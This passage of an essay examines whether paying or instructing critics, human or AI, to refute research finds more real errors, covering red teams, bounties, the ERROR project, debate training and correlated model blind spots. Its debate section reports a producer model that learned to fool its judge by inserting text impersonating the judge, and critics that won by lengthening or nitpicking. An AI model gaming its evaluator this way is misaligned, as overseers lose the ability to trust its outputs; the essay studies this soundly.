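Rerunning the analysis might have exposed the misreported test and would probably have exposed the minor faults in the code. It could not have revealed the manipulation's limitations, because a rerun doesn't test the manipulation. Repeating the study on a new sample with the same manipulation would have had the same limitations. Coles and his colleagues postponed submission and started another study because of the criticism.

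The stipends and donations came to $1,660, or about $330 per major issue. That seems cheap for a warning that changes a research plan, although the figure leaves out Arslan's time. Only about one report in six added a distinct critical issue. Some of the others repeated a colleague's point and some may have been too minor to count, so they were not necessarily mistaken, but Arslan had to judge them all.

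The donations, the part of the scheme most like a reward for refuting, seem to have mattered least. Team members said in interviews that the donations did not motivate them much and that they were happy to look for errors for decent pay. Lakens and Tiokhin had chosen a flat fee because they feared that the team might find little. They had also rejected co-authorship as a reward, because a critic who was too severe might make the paper unpublishable and lose the credit.

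Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that using such a team "can be done". The manuscript had not yet been peer reviewed by a journal, so reviewers might have found some of the five major problems anyway. Coles had also volunteered, and a less willing author might have disputed every report.

### Open rewards and closed ones

Arslan had already offered money for errors found in his own papers. He was copying the bug bounty, a software company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Arslan recalls in *Bug Bounty Program* that he had started with an anonymous form for reporting mistakes, which brought in only one submission, though it was a good one and led to a published correction. The bounty drew only small submissions.

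In *Get your research project reviewed by the red team* (2020), Arslan points out a more basic weakness of open bounties. The organiser of a red team knows how many people looked at the work, but someone who offers an open bounty probably hears only from those who found something. If nobody claims the money, the paper may be sound or nobody may have read it, and the person offering the bounty can't estimate what share of the errors the refuters found.

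Too many reports can be as much of a problem as too few. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, has paid readers for errors in his books for more than half a century, traditionally $2.56 to the first person to report each one. In late November 2026 he stopped examining new reports until he could publish updated lists of known errors, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026). Language models had let readers submit reports faster than he could check them, and he wrote that "the amount of available time is now less than zero". From a sample, he judged that most recent reports described real errors that somebody else had already found. Software bounties also attract false reports. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's submissions to the curl project had proved genuine, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

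### ERROR: paying for mistakes in published papers

ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), the largest attempt to bring bounties to science, avoids some of these problems by choosing both the papers and the reviewers. The psychologist Malte Elson started it at the University of Bern in February 2024 with Arslan and Ian Hussey. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, Elson complains that science relies on coincidences to find mistakes. For example, Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate an influential economics paper for a class assignment and found that a spreadsheet formula covered only 15 of the 20 intended countries. Herndon was repeating the work and had no bounty to claim, so his case also shows that regeneration can expose a bug when it includes a look at the original files.

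ERROR selects highly cited papers, mainly in psychology, and asks the authors for permission and data. As of August 2024 it paid as follows.

| Who | Payment in Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, for checking a paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer, as a bonus that grows with the severity of the errors | Up to a maximum of 2,500 |
| Authors, for answering questions and supplying data | 250 |
| Authors, if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | A further 250 |

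A reviewer earns more for finding a serious error and the authors earn more if there is none, much as in Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme. But the authors' bonus is small, and their reputation is surely a stronger motive. ERROR rules on how serious an error is, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* project page, so a reviewer cannot raise their own bonus just by using stronger language.

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack did the first review, of a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel on how people inhibit actions. Poldrack concentrated on the paper's survey of earlier studies and checked a tenth of them. He found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked papers and some values that Wessel had copied incorrectly, but none of this changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees check every study in the survey. Both men told The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that the trainees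 found further mistakes and introduced new ones. Nature reported that Wessel used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that at least one error remained.

Poldrack found the work quite unlike peer review. Reviewers normally criticise the design and interpretation, but here he closely checked whether what Wessel had done was correct. Wessel added that ordinary reviewers don't expect to dig through an author's analysis code. The money may have persuaded Poldrack to take part, although he remembers thinking that it sounded fun. But the different task and the access to the files could account for what he found.

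ERROR's most serious finding, in January 2025, concerned a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues on police killings in the United States. The paper reported that police killed Black people more disproportionately in regions where white residents showed more implicit racial prejudice on a reaction-time test, even after accounting for demographic differences. ERROR concluded that this finding did not hold, because the outcome in the statistical model, a difference between two proportions, did not properly adjust for the size of the local Black population.

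Subtracting Black people's share of the population from their share of those killed can give a misleading measure of disproportion. Suppose that in every region their share of those killed is twice their share of the population. Where they are 5% of residents, they make up 10% of those killed, a difference of 5 points. Where they are 30% of residents, they make up 60% of those killed, a difference of 30 points. The difference is six times as large in the second region, even though the disproportion is the same. Anything that varies with Black people's share of the population could then appear to predict disproportionate killing.

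When the reviewer, Will Lowe, reformulated the model, the link with prejudice was no longer statistically significant. A second finding, about stereotypes that associate Black people with weapons, still held. ERROR recommended a correction, and the paper's authors announced the verdict themselves, in posts that ERROR (2025) shared. Rerunning the original model on the original data would have reproduced the prejudice finding and missed the fault, which was in the choice of outcome.

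Elson wrote in *The ERROR project* that ERROR had published four complete reviews by July 2025, and that only this one had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. A reader's comment below Elson's letter quotes another of the four, which found a few likely typing errors in a paper about genetically modified food. One major error in four papers is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. The sample is also selective, because by August 2024 authors had agreed to a review of only 17 of the 134 papers ERROR had selected, and some of the other authors no longer had their data. Authors who kept good records and welcome scrutiny probably make fewer serious errors than those who don't.

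The project planned 100 reviews over four years but produced only four in the first 17 months, although a dozen more were under way in 2024. Finding reviewers is also difficult. They need the technical skill to judge where errors are likely, and those who have it are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who may hurt their careers by finding fault with a senior colleague. A bonus of a few thousand francs might not compensate for that risk. According to Elson, Hussey and colleagues in *ERЯOR*, one of the project's two major goals is to estimate whether paying for error detection saves more than it costs.

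*Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) introduces Audit Clinical Evidence, a newer group that audits medical trials. Its first two audits reported 139 violations of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited the flawed trials. Determined auditors can therefore find many problems in work that other researchers rely on, but the count doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many violations there were to find.

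Human refuters working at this pace could check only a tiny share of what AI agents now produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on theoretical problems. Within weeks they had so many results that they expect a full review to take months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they describe review as the scarce resource.

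### The missing comparison

Few of these projects had a comparison group without the incentive. The *BMJ* trial had a control group, but it varied the reviewers' training rather than their motives. Schwenk and Nemeth drew on controlled experiments, but these measured decisions and ideas. The Red Team Challenge and ERROR, which did look for errors in research, had no control group. Their reviewers received money, the original files and instructions to look for errors, and any of these could explain what they found.

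An experiment with planted errors could separate the effect of pay from the effect of instructions. Every reviewer would get the same paper, data, code and flat fee. Half would also get a bonus for each error that an adjudicator confirmed. Within each group, half would be told to refute the paper and half to review it. In the *BMJ* trial, the number of major errors found per reviewer had a standard deviation of 1.9 for the paper in which reviewers found the fewest on average. With the same spread, an experiment would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.9², or 57, reviewers with the bonus and 57 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of one major error. At the Red Team's rate of $200 each, the fees would come to about $23,000 before bonuses. The same reviewers should also check a paper with no planted errors, because a bonus might just lead them to raise more objections.

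## What changes when a language model is told or trained to refute

Part of that experiment is easy to run on a language model, because a researcher can show it the same text many times, change one sentence of the request, and count the errors it reports. But "incentive" can mean two things here. One is an instruction in the prompt, such as "find the errors in this paper", which affects only the response to that prompt. The other is a reward in training, where a program scores the model's attempts and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The instruction is like telling someone to play devil's advocate, while the reward is more like ERROR's bonuses, except that it changes how the critic behaves even after the scoring stops.

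### More errors found or more objections raised

Suppose a checker forms some suspicion about each result and objects when it passes a threshold. An incentive might lower the threshold, so that the checker objects on weaker grounds. Or it might make the checker better at telling flawed results from sound ones, so that the flawed ones arouse more suspicion. Either change raises recall. In this invented table, each checker examines 100 flawed results and 100 sound ones.

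| Checker | Flawed results flagged | Sound results flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Lower threshold | 73 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Better discrimination | 73 | 10 | 1.9 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), is a standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. A checker that flags sound results as often as flawed ones has a d′ of 0.

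A study that reports only recall doesn't distinguish the last two checkers, since both catch 73 flawed results. The checker with the lower threshold catches 23 more than the neutral one but also wrongly flags 15 more sound results. That may be worthwhile when false alarms are easy to dismiss, but researchers could get the same effect without a refuter by asking the neutral checker to report less likely flaws too.

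*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formula to a different decision, whether a model refuses an unsafe request. System prompts had a larger effect on how readily models refused than on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Instructions to find errors could easily work the same way.

### Telling a model to find errors

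*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) introduces ErrorBench, a test made from 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors marked by an annotator. Yang gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five versions of the prompt. One version asked the model whether the text had any errors and, if it did, asked for a list. Another said that the text contained errors and asked the model to find them, which is a very mild instruction to refute.

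The second version made little difference. GPT-5.4 reported 0.62 more errors per passage and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 0.55 more, while the other four models showed no statistically significant change. The lists did not become noticeably more accurate. On a 0-to-1 scale comparing a model's corrections with the annotator's, GPT-5.4's score went from 0.20 to 0.21 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.43 to 0.42. Even when the question was neutral, GPT-5.4 listed about seven errors too many.

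The other three versions stated a number of errors that was correct, two too high or two too low. When the stated number rose by four, from two too low to two too high, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the question was neutral. When the prompt stated that there were six, it listed six: the same real error, four spacing mistakes that did not exist, and a correctly used article. It missed the other three real errors both times.

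Every passage in ErrorBench contains errors, so the test can't measure false positives on clean text. Its results are still a good reason not to give a refuter a quota such as "find at least three flaws". All four GPT and Claude models produced more accurate lists when the prompt gave too low a number of errors than when it asked the neutral question, although the scale favours short lists of errors that are easy to confirm.

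An instruction can also tell the model how to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Some errors changed a number in the abstract to contradict a table, and others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when prompted for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when prompted to check the abstract's numbers against the results and statements about figures against the figures.

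Recall nearly doubled, counting only reviews that identified both where the error was and what was wrong. The models may have become better at telling errors from sound work, since the prompt told them what to compare. But Alharbi tried the second prompt only on papers with planted errors, so it is unknown whether the prompt also doubled the number of objections to clean papers. The prompt also named almost exactly the checks that would expose the planted errors, and a refuter working on a new result would not have that help.

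Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured both error rates in *Critical or Compliant?*. They took sound step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes and damaged some by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. A judge model then looked for errors under three prompts. The d′ values here come from applying the formula above to the published percentages.

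| What the prompt asked | Omissions caught | Clean explanations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error? | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Which of three defined errors, if any, is present? | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| The same, with an extra instruction to check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

Defining the errors made the judge much better at telling flawed explanations from clean ones. Pushing it further to look for omissions raised the share it caught by 11 percentage points, but it then flagged half of the clean explanations. It also became worse at finding the other errors. Its detection rate fell from 98% to 82% for contradictions and from 99% to 80% for invented details.

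Telling a model what an error looks like seems to help more than pressing it to find one. But the result overstates how useful the definitions are, because they matched the planted errors exactly. Park and colleagues point out that the errors that most need detecting are the ones the prompt's writer has not anticipated.

### Demanding more from each objection

Asking a refuter to explain each objection could encourage weak objections rather than discourage them, as it seems to in code review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked them to explain and fix faults than when it asked only for a verdict. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the comparison with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Asking for explanations and fixes raised false rejections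 from 3.7% to 5.9% and lowered missed bugs from 1.0% to 0.8%. By the formula above, d′ is about 4 in both cases, so the added request mainly lowered the models' threshold for rejecting a program.

The extra false alarms came with a benefit. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, and an adjudicator can check an explanation with a working fix much more easily than a bare verdict. The programs were short and the models were already nearly perfect on them, so the balance between false alarms and useful fixes could be different for a whole research project.

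Farrag also found that some apparent false alarms were correct. Counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit of the answer key. A model that objected to one of these programs would have lost marks for a correct objection. Anyone measuring a refuter's false-positive rate therefore has to examine its objections to supposedly sound results.

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, added a critic to challenge a reviewer's findings. They compared the final comments on 100 real code changes with those of human reviewers, using a score that falls for both missed and spurious problems. A single reviewer scored 0.495, and adding the critic lowered the score to 0.457. In one case the critic endorsed the reviewer's tentative concerns and added a speculative one of its own. In another it noticed a real bug the reviewer had missed, but gave in when the reviewer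 replied confidently without citing any code.

Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. The critic had to cite code that contradicted a finding or label its disagreement as only a concern. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code that resolved it. The score rose to 0.533. The gain may be smaller on new code, because Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the same benchmark. The change still makes sense, because it replaced prompts that rewarded agreement with ones that required each side to produce something the other could check.

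Without such evidence, an adversarial role may achieve very little. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to be adversarial, all agreed that a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL was real. A single empirical test showed that it did not exist.

### Rewarding a critic for winning

The best-known proposal for rewarding refutation in training is debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and that a human then judge which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents would improve by playing against each other, much as the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. The researchers hoped that lying would be a losing strategy,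 because the opponent earns its reward by exposing the lie. OpenAI explained that the agents could narrow a complicated dispute to simpler and simpler claims until a person could judge one directly.

In the version closest to adversarial replication, a producer answers a question and a critic attacks the answer. If the judge gives the producer a reward r between 0 and 1, the critic receives 1 − r. For example, if six of eight votes accept the answer, the producer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

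This reward lowers the critic's threshold for objecting. When the answer is correct, the critic gains nothing by admitting it, but an objection might win an occasional vote. A critic that learns to maximize this reward should therefore object to every answer. The judge then learns nothing from the fact that the critic objected, and has to tell good objections from bad ones.

Much of the earlier research tested whether critics help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this history. Critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code (OpenAI's CriticGPT, 2024), but the critics also reported problems that did not exist. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a text they could not see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates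 With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then showed that training the debaters to win made judges more accurate in a similar task. Debaters in these tasks can help just by quoting the hidden text. A refuter usually lacks this advantage because the adjudicator can open the same files.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested the 1 − r reward on competition-style mathematics problems. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as both producer and critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

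Without a critic, the producer learned during training to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The producer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

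Early in training the critic often conceded that an answer was right, but later it rarely did, much as its reward would predict. In some runs it was prompted to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it ended up objecting and nitpicking just as much as a critic prompted to attack. When an instruction and a reward conflict, the reward seems to affect behaviour more, at least after this much training.

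The critic also needed a length limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The experiment mainly measured the accuracy of the producer and the judge, so it shows that a rewarded critic can keep a producer accurate, but not that the critic found more errors than a neutral checker would.

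It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from rewarding the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic that was only prompted generally made the selected answers more accurate. Selecting the critiques that best defeated the answer didn't measurably improve accuracy further. The experiment used only 28 questions, and the group says it can't rule out a small effect.

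In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the producer. The results may differ because a producer in training has thousands of attempts to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment's producer only had its best answers selected, so it could not learn from one question to the next. If this explanation is right, rewarding a refuter matters most when the producer keeps adapting to it.

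### Rewarding a critic for being right

A reward can instead penalise the critic for damaging a correct answer. *ReCrit* (2026) compares an answer before and after a round of criticism. The reward is 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, −1 if a right answer becomes wrong, 0.6 if a right answer stays right, and −0.1 if a wrong answer stays wrong.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an objection always changes the answer, correcting a wrong one and spoiling a right one. If the answer has a probability p of being wrong, these numbers give an average reward of p − (1 − p) for objecting and 0.6(1 − p) − 0.1p for staying silent. Objecting is the better choice only when p is above about 59%. Under the 1 − r reward, objecting is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of winning a vote. However, calculating ReCrit's reward requires knowing the correct answers, and a refuter is most useful where nobody knows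 them.

Critics can learn from such rewards. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, using the true answers, and it learned to do so accurately. Another critic, trained to persuade the judge of the true verdict, improved only slowly. The model could evidently learn to recognise errors, so the difficulty was getting the judge to accept its findings. *RefCritic* (2025) trained two critics that averaged 68 and 77 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, and outscored most earlier methods. But the first critic's output grew from about 500 tokens (word fragments) to 3,500, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

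Elasky and colleagues found that a critic can help without any reward for refuting. Their critic could agree or disagree with an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged the answer after reading both the critic's argument and the producer's defence. In three of five pairings of models, this judge was more accurate than one that read only the defence. It accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones, so it was better at telling right from wrong answers rather than just more willing to reject answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

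Training can also move the threshold when nobody meant to train a refuter. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) compared how well several generations of Anthropic models found defects in documents. Later generations missed fewer defects but raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed roughly flat. The paper attributes this to stronger alignment training, although the generations surely differ in other ways. Someone who upgrades a refuter and sees it catch more errors should check its false-positive rate before concluding it has improved.

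### A fair comparison with a neutral checker

None of these experiments directly compares a neutral checker with a rewarded refuter. Researchers could do so by training two copies of the same model on the same material for the same number of steps. They would reward one copy for correctly classifying results as sound or flawed, and the other whenever an adjudicator accepted its objection. Each copy would then work under two prompts, one to review and one to refute, as in the suggested experiment with human reviewers.

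The two copies also need equal computing budgets when they are tested, because extra attempts can improve discrimination on their own. The neutral checker in the first table has 50% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Suppose it examined each result three times, made independent errors each time, and objected only when at least two attempts found a fault. Its recall would stay at 50%, but its false-positive rate would fall to 2.8%, which would raise d′ from 1.3 to 1.9 without any incentive.

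Real attempts share mistakes. When Park and colleagues ran a verifier five times on each of 50 explanations with a missing step, it caught the omission in 28.4% of attempts. Independent attempts at that rate would have caught about 81% of the omissions at least once, but the verifier caught only 42%. The effect of a larger budget therefore has to be measured. Arcadia Alignment measured it by giving the producer as many extra tokens as the longest debate used. The debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs.

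Both copies should see identical materials, because context alone can move the threshold for objecting. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers rejected correct work 21 percentage points more often when they saw a longer record of how it had been done, with no change in their ability to tell correct work from incorrect. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reported the opposite effect from an earlier episode of auditing and repair, which made verifiers less ready to object in all 15 combinations of model and wording. False alarms fell by more than detection did, so the higher threshold was an improvement in this case.

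The test should mix flawed and sound results, and include kinds of error that neither the training nor the prompts mentioned. An adjudicator who doesn't know which copy raised an objection should check it, by running a test where possible. If each copy also states its confidence in every objection, the researchers can adjust the cut-offs until both wrongly flag, say, 10% of the sound results, and then compare recall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 50% to 60%, they would need about 385 flawed results for each copy (7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1²). They would probably need fewer if both copies checked the same results.

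A refuter trained on the 1 − r reward may claim to be certain of everything, which would make its stated confidence useless. The researchers would have to use the adjudicator's confidence in each objection instead, and count the adjudicator's work as part of the refuter's budget.

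## When the refuter misses the same errors as the producer

Recall measures how many errors a checker catches, but not which ones. A producer usually checks its own work before reporting it, so the errors that remain are mostly ones it is bad at noticing. A refuter that is bad at noticing the same errors will catch few of them, even if it scores well on a general test.

### A model from software reliability

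Engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program to make critical software safer, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea and found that the versions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Eckhardt and Lee had proposed the year before that programs written separately can still fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

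Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to two checkers who examine one program. For any fault f, let a(f) be the probability that the first checker misses it and b(f) the probability that the second does. The model assumes that, for any particular fault, one checker's luck does not affect the other's. The probability that both miss a randomly chosen fault is then:

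E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E is an average over faults, weighted by how common each is. The product E[a]E[b] is the answer for two checkers whose weaknesses are unrelated. The covariance, Cov(a, b), corrects for any relationship between their weaknesses. It is positive when faults that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other.

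Suppose data faults and coding slips are equally common, and a regenerator misses 90% of the data faults but only 10% of the coding slips. The table pairs this regenerator with four possible second checkers.

| Second checker | Data faults missed | Coding slips missed | Average missed | Missed by both checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another regenerator like the first | 90% | 10% | 50% | 41% |
| A regenerator that works harder | 80% | 0% | 40% | 36% |
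| A checker with no particular strengths | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A refuter with the opposite strengths | 10% | 90% | 50% | 9% |

The first figure in the last column is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2, or 41%. If the two checkers had the same average miss rates but missed faults independently, they would both miss 25%, so the covariance is 0.41 − 0.25, or +0.16. For the refuter with the opposite strengths, the covariance is −0.16. If the first regenerator corrects everything it finds, 90% of the remaining faults are data faults. Another regenerator would miss 82% of the remaining faults, while the refuter would miss 18%.

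The regenerator that works harder has the best average in the table, but when paired with the first regenerator, it leaves four times as many faults as the refuter does. An instruction to refute could therefore help by making a checker more diligent, which improves its average, or by making it look in different places, which changes the kinds of faults it finds and misses. The second change helps much more here, but a test that reports only average recall would not reveal it.

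Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Some computer science students learned to look for faults by reading code, and others by testing how the program behaved. The analysis covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers, who each examined two programs with eight planted faults in each program. The code checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved labels for parts of a train's route, while the testers missed 29%. The code checkers did better on the other faults, missing 33% while the testers missed 55%.

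The researchers used the miss rates for each fault to calculate that two code checkers would miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. Replacing the second code checker with a tester therefore helped, even though the testers were the weaker group. If the two methods' miss rates had been unrelated across faults, with the same averages, the mixed pair would have missed 20.6%, so the methods had slightly opposite strengths.

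Neither group had an instruction to refute. Everyone was looking for faults, and the difference in profile came from how they looked.

### A different task

An agent told to refute a result may still check it the way the producer did and miss the same errors. In the invented example of the leaked test, the refuter found the 250 shared questions because it searched the training data, which the rebuilding agent had no reason to do. Another refuter with the same instruction might have reread the code line by line, as the producer probably had, and found nothing.

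*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives a small example, from checks of its own drafts, of how much a reviewer's task can affect which errors it finds. A language model in a new session found 15 errors, including numbers that disagreed between the abstract and the tables. A later session focused on the references found that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. The earlier reviewer had checked whether the numbers were consistent but not whether the cited people were real. Neither session included the conversation that produced the draft, so the task was probably the main difference between them.

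Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, varied the task more deliberately. Three models from different families each audited two code libraries, once as an attacker, once as a defender and once as an architect. When a model changed roles, on average 23% of the findings across its two lists appeared on both. The change of role may not account for all of that difference, because two sessions in the same role would also have produced different lists, and no sessions were repeated to measure how different. Nor did anyone check that the findings were real defects, so some of the variety may have been noise.

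### A fresh context

Context isolation is the easiest way to separate a refuter from a producer: the operator opens a new conversation and supplies the finished work without the reasoning behind it. A model that reviews its work in the original conversation can see its earlier justifications and may repeat them. Some evidence also suggests that models treat their own text differently. Ken Tsui found that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when someone else supplied the text.

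Song tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session, using 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model found 27% of the planted errors in a fresh session and 28% in the original conversation. The fresh reviews contained fewer other objections, so 32% of their findings matched a planted error, compared with 26% for reviews in the original conversation. On a score that combines the two measures, the difference could easily be chance.

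The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions. Song later re-examined the records and found that, in one of the runs that used the original conversation, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the run. Without it, the advantage over a single review in the original conversation was no longer statistically significant. A fresh session still beat a second review in the same conversation, but this comparison is also imperfect because the fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean.

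The overlap between reviews is better evidence about blind spots. In Song's later analysis of the same data, two fresh reviews of the same work shared 52% of their findings, two reviews from original conversations shared 62%, and one of each shared 60%. The mixed pairs overlapped more than the fresh pairs, but they should have overlapped less than both other kinds if a fresh context gave the model different blind spots.

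Isolating reviewers can still be worthwhile because a refuter that reads another reviewer's opinion may adopt that reviewer's mistake. The two will then miss more faults together than the covariance formula predicts, since the formula assumes that whether one checker misses a given fault does not affect whether the other does. Isolation prevents these additional shared misses, but reviewers can still share the weaknesses they started with.

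### Another model family

Models from different developers presumably differ more than two sessions of one model, but they also learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

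When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often in these cases. On the first leaderboard, the estimates by Kim and colleagues imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. If this pattern has continued, today's strongest models may share more of their mistakes than the models in the study did.

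Such agreement is most harmful when a refuter works out its own answer and compares it with the producer's, because a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. Different answers would show that at least one was wrong. But the result doesn't carry over directly to refuting research, because choosing an answer is a different task from finding a flaw in an argument. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both miss a given error.

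Song measured how well reviewers find errors by having GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models review the 30 pieces of work by Claude. The neutral prompts asked the reviewer to check the work and find any errors. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (57%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (43%). Song ran each kind of review three times, and the worst mixed pair found 45%, slightly more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

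The two models still had weaknesses in common. In the best mixed pair, the Claude review missed 63% of the errors and the GPT-5.4 review missed 57%. If their weaknesses had been unrelated, both reviews would have missed the same 36% of errors. They actually shared 43%, a covariance of about +0.07. Using a second model family reduced the overlap, but the models' weaknesses were still far from opposite, unlike those in the invented table.

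GPT-5.4 may also have been a better reviewer than Claude on average. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The cheapest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude on its own work.

The results for different kinds of work are better evidence of a change in profile. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside reviewer outscored all four with Claude. On code, a fresh Claude session scored highest. Song did not test these differences statistically. A program matched findings to planted errors with no human check, and it could credit a finding merely for naming the right line. Still, different profiles would produce a reversal between kinds of work, and a difference in average ability alone would not explain it.

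A larger study, Mueller's *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), is less encouraging about using a variety of models. It compared panels of up to eight models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Even when all eight models' comments were pooled, they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers', so eight models scored papers only about as well as two or three people. Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

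Human reviewers can also raise mistaken objections, so the models may have been right to omit some of the objections that humans raised. But given the study's results, adding more model families seems unlikely to remove the blind spots by itself.

A refuter's ability matters as well as its model family. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an experiment in which one capable model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and reviewers of widely varying ability checked its answers. The model caught more of its own wrong answers than any other reviewer did, but it also rejected 35% of its correct ones, and its final accuracy did not improve significantly. The weakest reviewer had no measurable effect. An outside refuter that can't follow the work may differ from the producer in what it misses only because it misses nearly everything.

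In many accounts of successful refuters, the refuter differs from the producer in both model family and instruction. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Claude proposed results in economic theory, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, was instructed to break them. Codex caught three errors. One was a claim that a new way of calculating grades was necessary to avoid distorting students' incentives, when the standard way already avoided this. The author concludes only that such checking can catch real errors, because one example can't establish how often it does. The example also can't show whether Claude would have found the same errors with the same instruction.

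### Refute-or-Promote

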